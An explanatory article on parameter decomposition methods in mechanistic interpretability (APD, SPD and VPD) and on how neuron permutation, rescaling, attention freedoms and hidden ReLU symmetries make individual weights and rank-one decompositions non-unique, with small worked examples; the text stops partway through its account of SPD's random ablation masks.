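# Parameter decomposition and the symmetries of neural network weights

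## Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. Each method writes the complete list of a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that each component is simple and each input needs only a few of them. Researchers have published three methods so far: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026).

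All three work with whole vectors of weights, even though reading the weights one by one would be easier. Very different weight settings can compute exactly the same function, so the size of a single weight is weak evidence of what the network does.

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a vector b of biases, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The entries of the matrices are the weights, and each entry of a hidden layer's output is a neuron. A common nonlinearity is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so its output depends only on the input's component along the row vector and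 is always a multiple of the column vector. All the weights and biases can be listed in a single vector θ, which represents the network as a point in parameter space.

A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and inputs x, where g belongs to a group, so the changes can be undone and combined. Weights are identifiable when the function determines them uniquely, up to a stated list of symmetries accepted as harmless.

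### The main symmetries

Take two consecutive layers, W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the nonlinearity. Reordering the neurons in the middle changes nothing as long as their weights move with them. For a permutation matrix P, the change is

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹.

A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings, and "neuron 17" is only a label.

ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z), so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ. With one positive factor per neuron on the diagonal of a matrix D, this reads

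W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹.

The nonlinearity σ restricts which matrices can take the place of D. Without it, any invertible matrix could, and the middle layer would have no preferred coordinates. With σ, a matrix A qualifies only if some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) gives the permitted rescalings for several nonlinearities: any nonzero factor for powers such as z³, positive factors for ReLU, and only sign flips for tanh.

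GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, has no rescaling symmetry. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Doubling the input does not double the output, because GELU(2) is about 1.95 while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68. Reordering the neurons still leaves the network's output unchanged. Gated layers do have a rescaling symmetry. They multiply σ(Gx), entry by entry, with a second linear map Ux, so multiplying a row of U by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of the next matrix by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

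Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, have far more freedom. For two positions with vectors x and y, a head computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, and scores the pair by their inner product, xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. In the standard design no nonlinearity acts on the query or the key alone. So for any invertible M the change

W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → M⁻ᵀW_K

leaves every score as it was, because Mᵀ and M⁻ᵀ cancel in the product. (M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose.) The matrices that carry the content, called value and output, have a freedom of their own: W_V → NW_V, W_O → W_ON⁻¹ for any invertible N. Zhao and colleagues list both, along with the reordering of whole heads. In a head with 64 dimensions M has 4,096 free entries, and the scores depend on the query and key weights only through the product W_QᵀW_K. An individual row of W_Q could be almost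 anything.

Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use, removes most of this freedom from the queries and keys. It rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, so the score becomes xᵀW_QᵀRW_K y, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two positions. For query and key matrices of full rank, M is now a symmetry only if MᵀRM⁻ᵀ = R at every distance, so M must commute with the position rotations. These rotations turn each pair of coordinates at its own speed. Only matrices that rotate and scale each pair separately commute with all of them, which leaves two free numbers per pair. A 64-dimensional head therefore keeps 64 free numbers out of 4,096. The values and outputs keep their full freedom because the encoding applies only to queries and keys.

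One more symmetry runs through the whole transformer. Every layer reads from and adds to a shared running vector, the residual stream. Before a layer reads it, RMS normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains single out the coordinate axes, but one can fold them into the matrices that read the result, replacing W with W·diag(gains). What is left depends on the stream's axes only through its length, and rotations preserve length. So for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) one can make the change

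W_write → QW_write, W_read → W_readQᵀ

in every matrix that writes to or reads from the stream, including the first and last matrices of the model. At a width of 768 this is a family with 294,528 dimensions. Layer normalisation, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. That limits Q to matrices that preserve the all-ones direction, unless one folds the subtraction into the weights too.

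### A network with two neurons

A ReLU network with W₁ = diag(2, 1), W₂ = diag(1, 3) and no biases computes the function f(x) = (2 ReLU(x₁), 3 ReLU(x₂)). Rescaling neuron 1 by 10 changes the matrices to W₁ = diag(20, 1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 3), but the first output is 0.1 · ReLU(20x₁), which is still 2 ReLU(x₁).

| | Neuron 1, in | Neuron 1, out | Neuron 2, in | Neuron 2, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
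| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rescaled | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose someone ranks the weights by size to find the important ones. The largest is the outgoing weight of neuron 2 in the original network, but after rescaling it is the incoming weight of neuron 1, by a wide margin. Two weights originally tie for smallest at 1, whereas after rescaling the outgoing weight of neuron 1 is the smallest, and a pruning rule that deletes the smallest weight would eliminate the first output. The ranking now places neuron 1's two weights as the most and least important, although the network's behaviour has not changed. A factor of 1/10 would instead give diag(0.2, 1) and diag(10, 3), which rank the weights in yet another order.

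The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight is the same in both versions, 2 for neuron 1 and 3 for neuron 2. A quantity is invariant if a symmetry leaves it unchanged, and these products are invariant under rescaling. Stock and Gribonval (2021) generalized this to ReLU networks of any depth in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*. They described a network in terms of the paths through it, and no rescaling changes this description.

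A decomposition of the weights cannot be invariant in this sense, because the pieces must add up to the weights, and the weights change. But we can reasonably require it to be equivariant, meaning that the pieces transform exactly as the weights do. Splitting the little network into the two weights of neuron 1 and the two weights of neuron 2 is equivariant, because splitting the rescaled network gives the old pieces, rescaled. Splitting it into "the largest weight" and "the rest" is not equivariant, because a different weight is the largest after rescaling. Whether a parameter decomposition is equivariant depends on the criteria it uses to select its components.

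### When reordering and rescaling are the whole story

If reordering and rescaling were the only ambiguities, choosing a standard order and scale would give every weight a definite value. Networks with tanh come close to this case, with sign flips in place of rescaling. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs from 1992 and 1993 that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips.

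ReLU networks are messier. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, study what they call hidden symmetries, which connect weight settings that compute the same function but do not differ merely by reordering and positive rescaling. They describe four ways in which these arise:

- A neuron may stay off for every input, in which case small changes to its incoming weights have no effect.
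- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be on at the same time. The weight between them then either multiplies a zero or feeds a neuron that outputs zero, and its value does not matter.
- A later ReLU may flatten out structure that earlier layers built.
- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat slice of the space available to them, so that the next layer's weights can vary in directions that its inputs never visit.

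*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) classifies all the symmetries of ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. It proves that on a dense set of parameters, reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries. Some of the exceptions occur with almost any nonlinearity: neurons with zero outgoing weight, neurons that duplicate each other, and neurons whose output is constant. ReLU adds exactly one more class of exceptions, which comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

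That class can do real damage to an interpretation. Ramakrishnan gives two networks with three hidden neurons each:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks compute the same function; at the origin, both give −6. Yet every neuron in the second network is on where its counterpart in the first is off. The second neuron, for example, is on when x₁ < −1 in one network and when x₁ > −1 in the other. By the identity, flipping a neuron changes its output by a linear term, and the three linear terms cancel here because the three rows of incoming weights add up to zero. A small random change to any row breaks the cancellation, which is why the theorem can hold on a dense set. GELU satisfies the same identity, GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so the same construction works for GELU networks.

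In deeper networks, the exceptions can no longer be dismissed as coincidences. Grigsby and colleagues published a proof that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. The proof relies on a lemma that Ramakrishnan's pair contradicts, so it needs at least a repair. The conclusion still looks safe, because *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves the stronger result that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two wide has an open set of identifiable parameters. It follows that the maximum number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since rescaling removes one direction for each hidden neuron. The two-neuron network above, with biases added, has 12 parameters,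 so its maximum is 10.

However, an open set can be small, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training ends inside it. Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of networks whose functions no smaller version of the architecture could compute. A continuous family of different weight settings still computes each network's function, so redundant neurons are not the only source of hidden symmetries.

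How common are the bad cases? Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, answer this for networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. Outside a negligible set of degenerate settings, identifiability depends only on the signs of the second hidden layer's weights and biases. It fails in three situations:

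- Some neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. The layer below never outputs negative numbers, so this neuron is always off.
- Some neuron has only positive ones. It is always on and acts as a linear map, which leaves some of its weights free.
- All neurons of the second layer have a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and biases are negative.

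The third case comes from the way the layers fit together. Suppose one first-layer neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁), another computes h₂, and the second layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1). This can be positive only when x₁ is above 1, well inside the range where h₁ equals x₁. Replacing h₁ with ReLU(x₁ + 0.5) and the −1 with −1.5 leaves the output the same everywhere, even though the first neuron now switches on at −0.5 instead of 0.

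Gegenfurtner and colleagues use the sign conditions to derive bounds on the share of parameter settings in a ball around zero that are identifiable. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the share is between 99.0 and 99.5 per cent. With ten neurons in the first and a thousand in the second, it is between 2 and 61 per cent, because a single bad neuron is enough to make the whole network unidentifiable. They also show that checking layers in pairs is not sufficient, since a three-layer stack can be unidentifiable even when its first two layers together are identifiable and so are its last two.

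Grigsby and colleagues studied the same question experimentally by estimating how many independent ways changing the parameters of a randomly initialised network can change the function it computes. Their results suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth grows, and rises towards one as width and input dimension grow together. These results may not hold for trained networks.

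Shahverdi and colleagues still describe finding a full description of the symmetries of ReLU networks of arbitrary depth as a well-known open problem, but *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) claims to solve it. According to that paper, some symmetries span at least three layers, so changes confined to one layer at a time cannot account for all the ambiguity. Much less is certain for attention. Zhao and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Henry and colleagues for a simplified attention layer without the softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. For attention with the softmax, there is a conjecture with numerical support.

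These theorems all concern networks that agree on every possible input. An interpretability method uses a dataset, and more weight settings produce the same outputs on a dataset than on all possible inputs. If x₂ is zero throughout the data, both weights of neuron 2 in the small example can take any value without changing the outputs on that data. The theorems therefore give a lower limit on the ambiguity in practice.

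### Superposition is a different problem

Superposition may make a network's neurons hard to interpret, even after every symmetry has been accounted for and the neurons have been put in a standard order and scale. *Parameter Identifiability of a Deep Feedforward ReLU Neural Network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) therefore seems too optimistic in stating that recovering a network's parameters from its function guarantees that one can interpret the features in its hidden layers.

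Superposition is the use of more features or circuits than a layer has neurons, at the price of small interference. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a set of weights that together carry out some piece of the computation. Suppose a layer with two linear units has to carry three features. It can give them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

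(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2).

To read a feature back, the next layer takes the inner product with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the features exactly. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so both come out at half strength. The arrangement works well when features rarely occur together, which we would expect if each feature is something rare, such as a particular surname or a particular programming error.

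The first unit in this layer responds to all three features, so it has no single meaning. Changing coordinates does not help, because two axes are too few to give each feature its own. In the earlier two-neuron network, each neuron has one clear role, but its weights can still be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Choosing a standard scale would remove that ambiguity, but it would not separate the three features in this layer.

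Superposition affects weights as well as neurons. When several circuits run through the same neurons, they also share weights, and each shared entry of the weight matrix is the sum of their contributions. Sorting the entries into groups, one per circuit, cannot recover those contributions because it assigns each entry entirely to one circuit.

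## Splitting the weights into parts that sum to the original

Suppose a weight equals 5 because one circuit contributes 7 and another contributes −2. Two vectors that add up to the network's weights can keep these contributions separate, because both can have a nonzero entry for the same weight. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) bases APD on this idea. APD represents each mechanism, meaning a part of the computation the network has learned, by a parameter component, which is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network.

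Braun and colleagues work in parameter space for fairly simple reasons. Training changes the whole weight vector step by step, so whatever a network learns ends up in that vector. The full weight vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so vectors in between may do part of what the network does. Such a vector can also have nonzero entries in several neurons, attention heads and layers at once. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in a few neurons scattered over several layers. One vector in parameter space can hold this fact even though no single neuron or layer does. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that use the fact, but removing the vector from the weights should not affect the output on any other input.

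Splitting the weights into parts that sum to the original assumes that mechanisms combine by addition. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity, and they regard whether it holds for realistic networks as an empirical question. It holds approximately in the small networks they studied, and in existing theoretical constructions of networks that compute in superposition.

### Three criteria and a count of bits

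A network has endlessly many decompositions into vectors, so Braun and colleagues set three criteria for a good one:

- Parameter faithfulness: the components sum to the network's weights.
- Minimality: each input needs as few components as possible.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Each criterion is easy to satisfy if one ignores the others. A single component equal to the whole network is perfectly faithful, and every input needs only one component, but it explains nothing. Making every individual weight its own component is also faithful, and no component could be simpler, but a typical input would need a huge number of them. A neuron-by-neuron description is less extreme and still accurate, but it is too long, and its parts have mixed roles.

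The motive behind minimality and simplicity is the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. Here the thing to describe is which components the network uses on each input, and how strongly. Suppose there are 1,000 components and it takes 8 bits to record a strength. Recording every strength takes 8,000 bits per input. If only five components matter, and each is a single rank-one matrix, one can name those five at about 10 bits each and add their strengths, for a total of 90 bits. In general, with C components and α bits per strength, the cost of an input x is

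bits(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c)),

where the sum runs over the components P_c that x needs, and rank(P_c) adds up the ranks of the component's matrices in all layers. Using fewer components shortens the sum, and giving them lower rank makes each term smaller.

The formula doesn't count the length of the description of the components themselves, so a huge collection of specialised components has a short description by this measure. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the paper that introduced VPD, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also concede that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

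### Matching the weights is stricter than matching the behaviour

The original weights enter through the first criterion. APD enforces it with a faithfulness loss, the mean squared difference between the N weights θ and the sum of the components:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σᵢ (θᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)².

A loss that compared only outputs would be weaker than the faithfulness loss. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, rescaling one neuron changed the matrices from diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 3) to diag(20, 1) and diag(0.1, 3) without changing the function. Components that sum to the rescaled matrices reproduce the original network's behaviour exactly, but their faithfulness loss is (18² + 0.9²)/8, or about 40.6, because two of the eight weights differ from the originals.

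Faithfulness requires the components to sum to the weights that training happened to produce, even though other weights compute the same function. It gives no reason to think that the trained weights are special. If training had ended at the rescaled weights, the components would have to sum to those instead.

Braun and colleagues see another advantage of parameter decomposition over sparse dictionary learning, a popular method that describes a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a learned list. Longer lists tend to split a direction into finer variants, a problem known as feature splitting. The list can grow freely because nothing ties it to the network's weights. Braun and colleagues argue that the number of parameter components cannot grow this way, because with extra components the total would no longer equal the original weights. The sum requirement alone is not enough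 to prevent this growth, as an example below shows.

### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

An APD component has as many numbers as the network. If the number of components grows with the size of the network, the memory needed grows with the square of the parameter count in the worst case. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, so 10,000 full-size components would take about 280 billion numbers.

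Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found this wasteful if most mechanisms have low rank and occupy only a few layers. SPD instead splits each weight matrix W separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

A subcomponent takes the inner product of the layer's input with the read vector V_c and outputs the result along the write vector U_c. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, against 2.4 million for the full matrix. But each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so it can't describe a mechanism that spans several layers, which is the feature that made parameter space attractive. Describing such a mechanism requires grouping subcomponents afterwards.

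The number of subcomponents may exceed the rank of the matrix, which matters for superposition. The previous section placed three features in a layer of two units, in directions 120 degrees apart. The matrix that writes them there is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |

The matrix has rank two, so singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, yields only two pieces. One such split gives each unit its own piece, and features 2 and 3 then each require both. With three pieces, each column can have its own, so each feature requires only one. When features appear one at a time and equally often, this lowers the average number of pieces per input from 5/3 to 1.

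In APD and SPD the components sum to the weights only as closely as the faithfulness loss makes them. VPD makes the sum exact by defining a delta component for each matrix as whatever is left over:

Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

VPD treats the delta component as never needed, so deleting any fraction of it should leave the output unchanged. Unlike a subcomponent, it can have any rank, and it could in principle hide a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore penalize the mean square of its entries.

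VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for the language model's 24 matrices, and 9,972 of these were still in appreciable use at the end. Each matrix can have rank up to 768, so the 24 together could need as many as 18,432 rank-one subcomponents. If the trained matrices have close to full rank, as one would expect, the subcomponents in use are too few to sum to them, and the rest of the weights must lie in idle subcomponents and in the delta components. This remainder has little effect on the model's behaviour. Removing the delta components raises its prediction error (measured by cross-entropy) from 2.71 to 2.72. The delta components are not quite inert, though, since the original model had already reached 2.72 after 82 per cent of its training compute.

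Some parameters are left out of the decomposition. APD and SPD treat the biases as a separate component that is active on every input, although one could include them in the decomposition by adding a column to each weight matrix. In VPD's language model, the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions are not decomposed either.

### How little the sum determines

If a hundredth vector is defined as the network's weights minus the sum of any 99 vectors in parameter space, even random ones, the full set has a faithfulness loss of exactly zero. Braun and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the first 99 vectors are the weights of separate expert networks, each trained on one of the tasks the original network can perform. The components add up to the original weights, and every input needs only one of them, the right expert, but they may have nothing to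 do with how the original network works.

VPD defines its delta component by the same subtraction, as the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents. Any set of subcomponents therefore sums to the weights once its delta component is added, so the exact sum is no evidence that the subcomponents are right. The penalty on the delta component's size and the other losses constrain the subcomponents.

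Restricting the pieces to rank one helps, but a large ambiguity remains. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the write vectors, and V the matrix whose columns are the read vectors, so that the subcomponents sum to UVᵀ. For every invertible matrix R,

UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ).

The columns of UR and the rows of R⁻¹Vᵀ give a new set of rank-one pieces with the same sum. Rhodes (2009) notes in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* the well-known fact that matrices of rank two or more have no unique expression as a sum of rank-one matrices. The same algebra applies to the value and output matrices of an attention head, where the change of coordinates altered the weights but preserved the function. Here the weights stay the same and only our description of them changes, so the ambiguity comes from the decomposition and not from the raw weights.

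Some choices of R change only the order of the pieces or the scaling of the vectors within them. A diagonal R multiplies each write vector by some number r and divides the matching read vector by r, so their product stays the same. With r = −1, both vectors flip sign. If R is a permutation, it renumbers the pieces. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a factorisation essentially unique when only reordering and scaling remain free, and U and V can be unique at most in this sense.

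U or V can be misleading when read in isolation, even if the freedom in choosing them leaves the subcomponent unchanged. The length of V_c means nothing by itself, because rescaling U_c can compensate for any change in it. To measure how strongly a subcomponent responds to an input, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore take the inner product of V_c with the input and multiply it by the length of U_c. Rescaling doesn't affect this measure, but flipping the signs of both vectors reverses its sign. It is therefore meaningful that two inputs produce responses of opposite sign, but which response is positive is a matter of convention.

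Every other R mixes the pieces and produces different ones. With 768 subcomponents, R has 589,824 entries, and scaling accounts for only 768 of them. An interpretation of the individual pieces depends on the other 589,056 entries.

### The identity matrix

The smallest example is the 2×2 identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged. One way to split it is along the axes:

I = (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1).

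Another uses axes turned by 45 degrees:

I = ½(1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1).

Both are exact sums of two rank-one pieces, and any other angle would also work. The pieces don't have to be perpendicular, since (1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) + (1, 1)ᵀ(0, 1) also equals the identity. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer any of these.

Suppose every input lies on one of the two axes. For the input (3, 0), the first piece of the axis split returns (3, 0) and the second returns zero, so one piece is enough. The turned pieces return (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and both are needed to produce (3, 0). Minimality therefore selects the axis split. If the inputs lay on the diagonals instead, the turned split would need one piece per input and the axis split two, so minimality would select the turned split for the same matrix.

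| Inputs | Axis split | Turned split |
|---|---|---|
| On one axis at a time | 1 piece | 2 pieces |
| On one diagonal at a time | 2 pieces | 1 piece |
| Both coordinates vary freely | 2 pieces | 2 pieces |

In the last case the splits tie, as does every other split into two rank-one pieces. (Any inputs that fall on a special direction make up a negligible share.) Data between these extremes break the tie only weakly. If one input in ten lies on an axis and the rest vary freely, the axis split needs 1.9 pieces on average and the turned split needs 2. In training, the other losses could easily outweigh a difference this small.

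A tie does little harm if one interprets the tied pieces together. If every input needs both pieces, their sum is the identity whichever split training finds, and that sum is the real component. Bushnaq and colleagues make this point about a matrix in one of SPD's test networks. Its 50 subcomponents are always active together and "need not align with any particular basis", so it would be a mistake to interpret each one separately.

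The identity matrix also shows that feature splitting can occur even when the components must sum to the original weights. If the inputs lie on either axis or either diagonal, each one is reproduced perfectly by one of the four pieces from the two splits. The four pieces sum to twice the identity, but adding a fifth component equal to −I corrects the total. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same trick for a whole network, where a separate component for every training example, plus one that restores the sum, amounts to a lookup table.

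Mechanistic faithfulness rules out this trick. It requires that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The trick fails because keeping only the piece for the horizontal axis and one diagonal piece turns the input (1, 0) into (1.5, 0.5). In a purely linear layer, the requirement means that every unneeded piece must return zero on that input. It follows that at most two of the four directions can use a single piece, while the other two need both. When all four directions are equally common, the lowest possible average is therefore 1.5 pieces. Any two directions can be the ones that use a single piece, so there are six equally good splits. The requirement stops the components from multiplying, as Braun and colleagues hoped, but several splits can still be equally good for the same data.

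### Uniqueness theorems in neighbouring fields

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which sparsity makes a factorisation unique. They consider data of the form y = Aa, where the columns of A are an unknown dictionary and each code a has at most k nonzero entries. They assume the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same data. Given enough varied samples, any other dictionary that explains the data using codes with at most k nonzero entries equals A up to reordering and scaling of its columns.

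If the dictionary has m columns, k + 1 random samples for each possible choice of k columns are enough. That is 135 samples for m = 10 and k = 2, and about 50 trillion for m = 1,000 and k = 5. This is an upper limit on the number needed, and Hillar and Sommer expect that it can be lowered.

The proof for k = 1 is short, and a version of it works for weights. This version applies to a single linear layer W, where each input has only one nonzero coordinate. It assumes that no column of W is zero or a multiple of another column, that W is split into rank-one pieces, and that mechanistic faithfulness holds exactly.

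1. An unneeded piece returns zero, as in the identity example, so the pieces that an input needs must produce the whole output.
2. Splitting W into its columns meets the requirement with one piece per input. No split can do better, so a minimal split also uses exactly one piece per input.
3. One piece cannot serve two coordinates. All outputs of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single vector, and two columns of W would then be multiples of each other.
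4. Each coordinate therefore has its own piece, which returns the right column on that coordinate and zero on all others. The pieces are the columns of W, and any further pieces are zero.

The argument does not require the columns to be independent, so it also applies to the three features in two units. But if one column is a multiple of another, a single piece can handle both inputs, and counting pieces per input then gives no reason to keep the two columns in separate pieces.

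Tensor decomposition offers a different route to uniqueness. A tensor here is a stack of matrices, and one looks for a single set of rank-one pieces that builds every matrix in the stack, with different amounts of each piece in each matrix. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved that such a decomposition is often unique even though the decomposition of a single matrix is not. The condition, in the form that Rhodes gives, uses the Kruskal rank of a set of vectors: the largest number j such that any j of them are linearly independent. Let k_U, k_V and k_G be the Kruskal ranks of the write vectors, the read vectors and the lists of amounts. If

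k_U + k_V + k_G ≥ 2r + 2,

where r is the number of pieces, then the pieces are unique up to order, and the vectors up to scaling.

Suppose the identity is stacked on top of diag(1, 2). The axis pieces build the identity in amounts (1, 1) and diag(1, 2) in amounts (1, 2). All three Kruskal ranks are 2, so they sum to 6, which equals 2r + 2 for r = 2 pieces, and the axis split is therefore the only one. The turned pieces can't build diag(1, 2) because every combination of them has equal numbers on its diagonal. If the second matrix were twice the identity, each axis piece would appear in amount 1 in the first matrix and 2 in the second. The Kruskal rank of the amounts would then fall to 1, and the ambiguity would return.

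Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a decomposition to be unique. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) gives a broader criterion. It also cites a proof that relaxing Kruskal's inequality by even one would admit decompositions that are not unique.

The resemblance to parameter decomposition is close. The subcomponents needed on each input sum to a matrix, and the matrices for all inputs form a stack built from shared rank-one subcomponents. If we could observe that stack, Kruskal's theorem could apply even when there are more subcomponents than the rank of the full matrix W, up to 1,534 for a matrix with 768 rows and columns. But we observe only W and the network's outputs, so the method has to find the subcomponents and determine which ones each input needs at the same time.

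*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) comes closer to trained networks by studying ones that learn to classify inputs generated by hidden variables. If the representation has enough dimensions and training reaches the best possible loss, the part of the representation that affects the classification is a linear function of those variables. The matrix of this function is unknown, much like R above. If the variables are also sparse and a spark condition holds, one can recover them individually. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorems concern what a network represents, though, and do not establish how to divide its weights.

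Nobody seems to have published a uniqueness theorem for parameter decomposition itself. The four-step argument for a linear layer fails at its first step once a nonlinearity follows. If a ReLU neuron receives −3 in total, removing a piece that contributes −1 doesn't change the output, so an unneeded piece no longer has to return zero. The methods also enforce their criteria only approximately, through competing losses. Braun and colleagues claim only that APD could recover a network's mechanisms if the network has a unique set of them and those mechanisms add up linearly, and they prove neither condition.

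## Deciding which components an input needs

Minimality counts the components that an input needs, so a method has to test whether each one is needed. It can remove a component and check whether the output changes, but the result can depend on which other components are also missing. With 1,000 components, there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations to test for every input, or infinitely many if components can be partially removed. APD, SPD and VPD each use a different shortcut, which affects the decompositions they accept.

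### APD: rank the components and keep the top k

APD begins by estimating how much each component matters to the output on an input x. Braun and colleagues use gradients for this, which measure how fast the output changes as each weight moves a little. For a network with one output f, multiplying the gradient by the component entry by entry and adding up the results gives an estimate of what removing the component P_c would do:

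attribution of P_c = Σᵢ (∂f/∂θᵢ) · P_c,ᵢ.

With several outputs, APD combines the estimates into one number per component. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Add up the k components with the highest attributions, which gives a new weight vector κ(x).
2. Run the network on x again, with κ(x) in place of the original weights θ.
3. Adjust the components to reduce the minimality loss D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x))), where D measures the difference between two outputs.

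In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also make the second run match some of the hidden activations, because the chosen components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation. Training on the chosen components should raise their attributions on the same data, so a chance ranking early in training could well persist.

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, but removing a component is usually a large change. Suppose an output equals min(1, z), and two components A and B each add 1.5 to z. Since z is 3, a small change to z doesn't affect the output, and both attributions are zero. Yet removing both components takes the output from 1 to 0. Braun and colleagues mention a common case in attention. When one position receives nearly all the weight, the softmax is saturated and the gradients through it become tiny.

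Gradients also take a lot of compute, because APD needs one backward pass through the network for each output. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 passes for a single prediction, although Braun and colleagues think randomised estimates could reduce this to one.

The choice of k is a more basic problem. Take the 2×2 identity matrix from the previous section, with inputs that lie on one axis at a time. If k is 1, only the axis split reproduces every input. If k is 2, the split turned by 45 degrees also works, which brings back the ambiguity that minimality was supposed to remove. If k is 1 but both coordinates vary freely, a single component has to contain the whole matrix.

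Real inputs presumably differ in how many mechanisms they use. Braun and colleagues therefore fix the total number of active components for a batch of inputs, not for each input. With a total of 300 for 100 inputs, some inputs might use one component and others six, but someone still has to guess the total. In their test networks, sharing the total caused some components to capture only part of a feature's computation, so several had to be active together. Bushnaq and colleagues, introducing SPD, report that APD recovered the known mechanisms of small networks only within a very narrow range of settings.

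### SPD: a learned importance and random masks

SPD uses neither attributions nor k. It gives every subcomponent a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1, which says how far the subcomponent resists removal on the input x. It then multiplies each subcomponent by an ablation mask m_c and runs the network with the masked weights W′:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

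W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ.

When a subcomponent's importance is 1, its mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. At an importance of 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and at 0.7 it lies between 0.7 and 1. Ideally, the masked network would give the same output as the original for every choice of the numbers r_c. Braun and colleagues had already given this strict definition of an inactive component in an appendix on APD, but APD's second run tests only the combination that leaves out every component below the cut.

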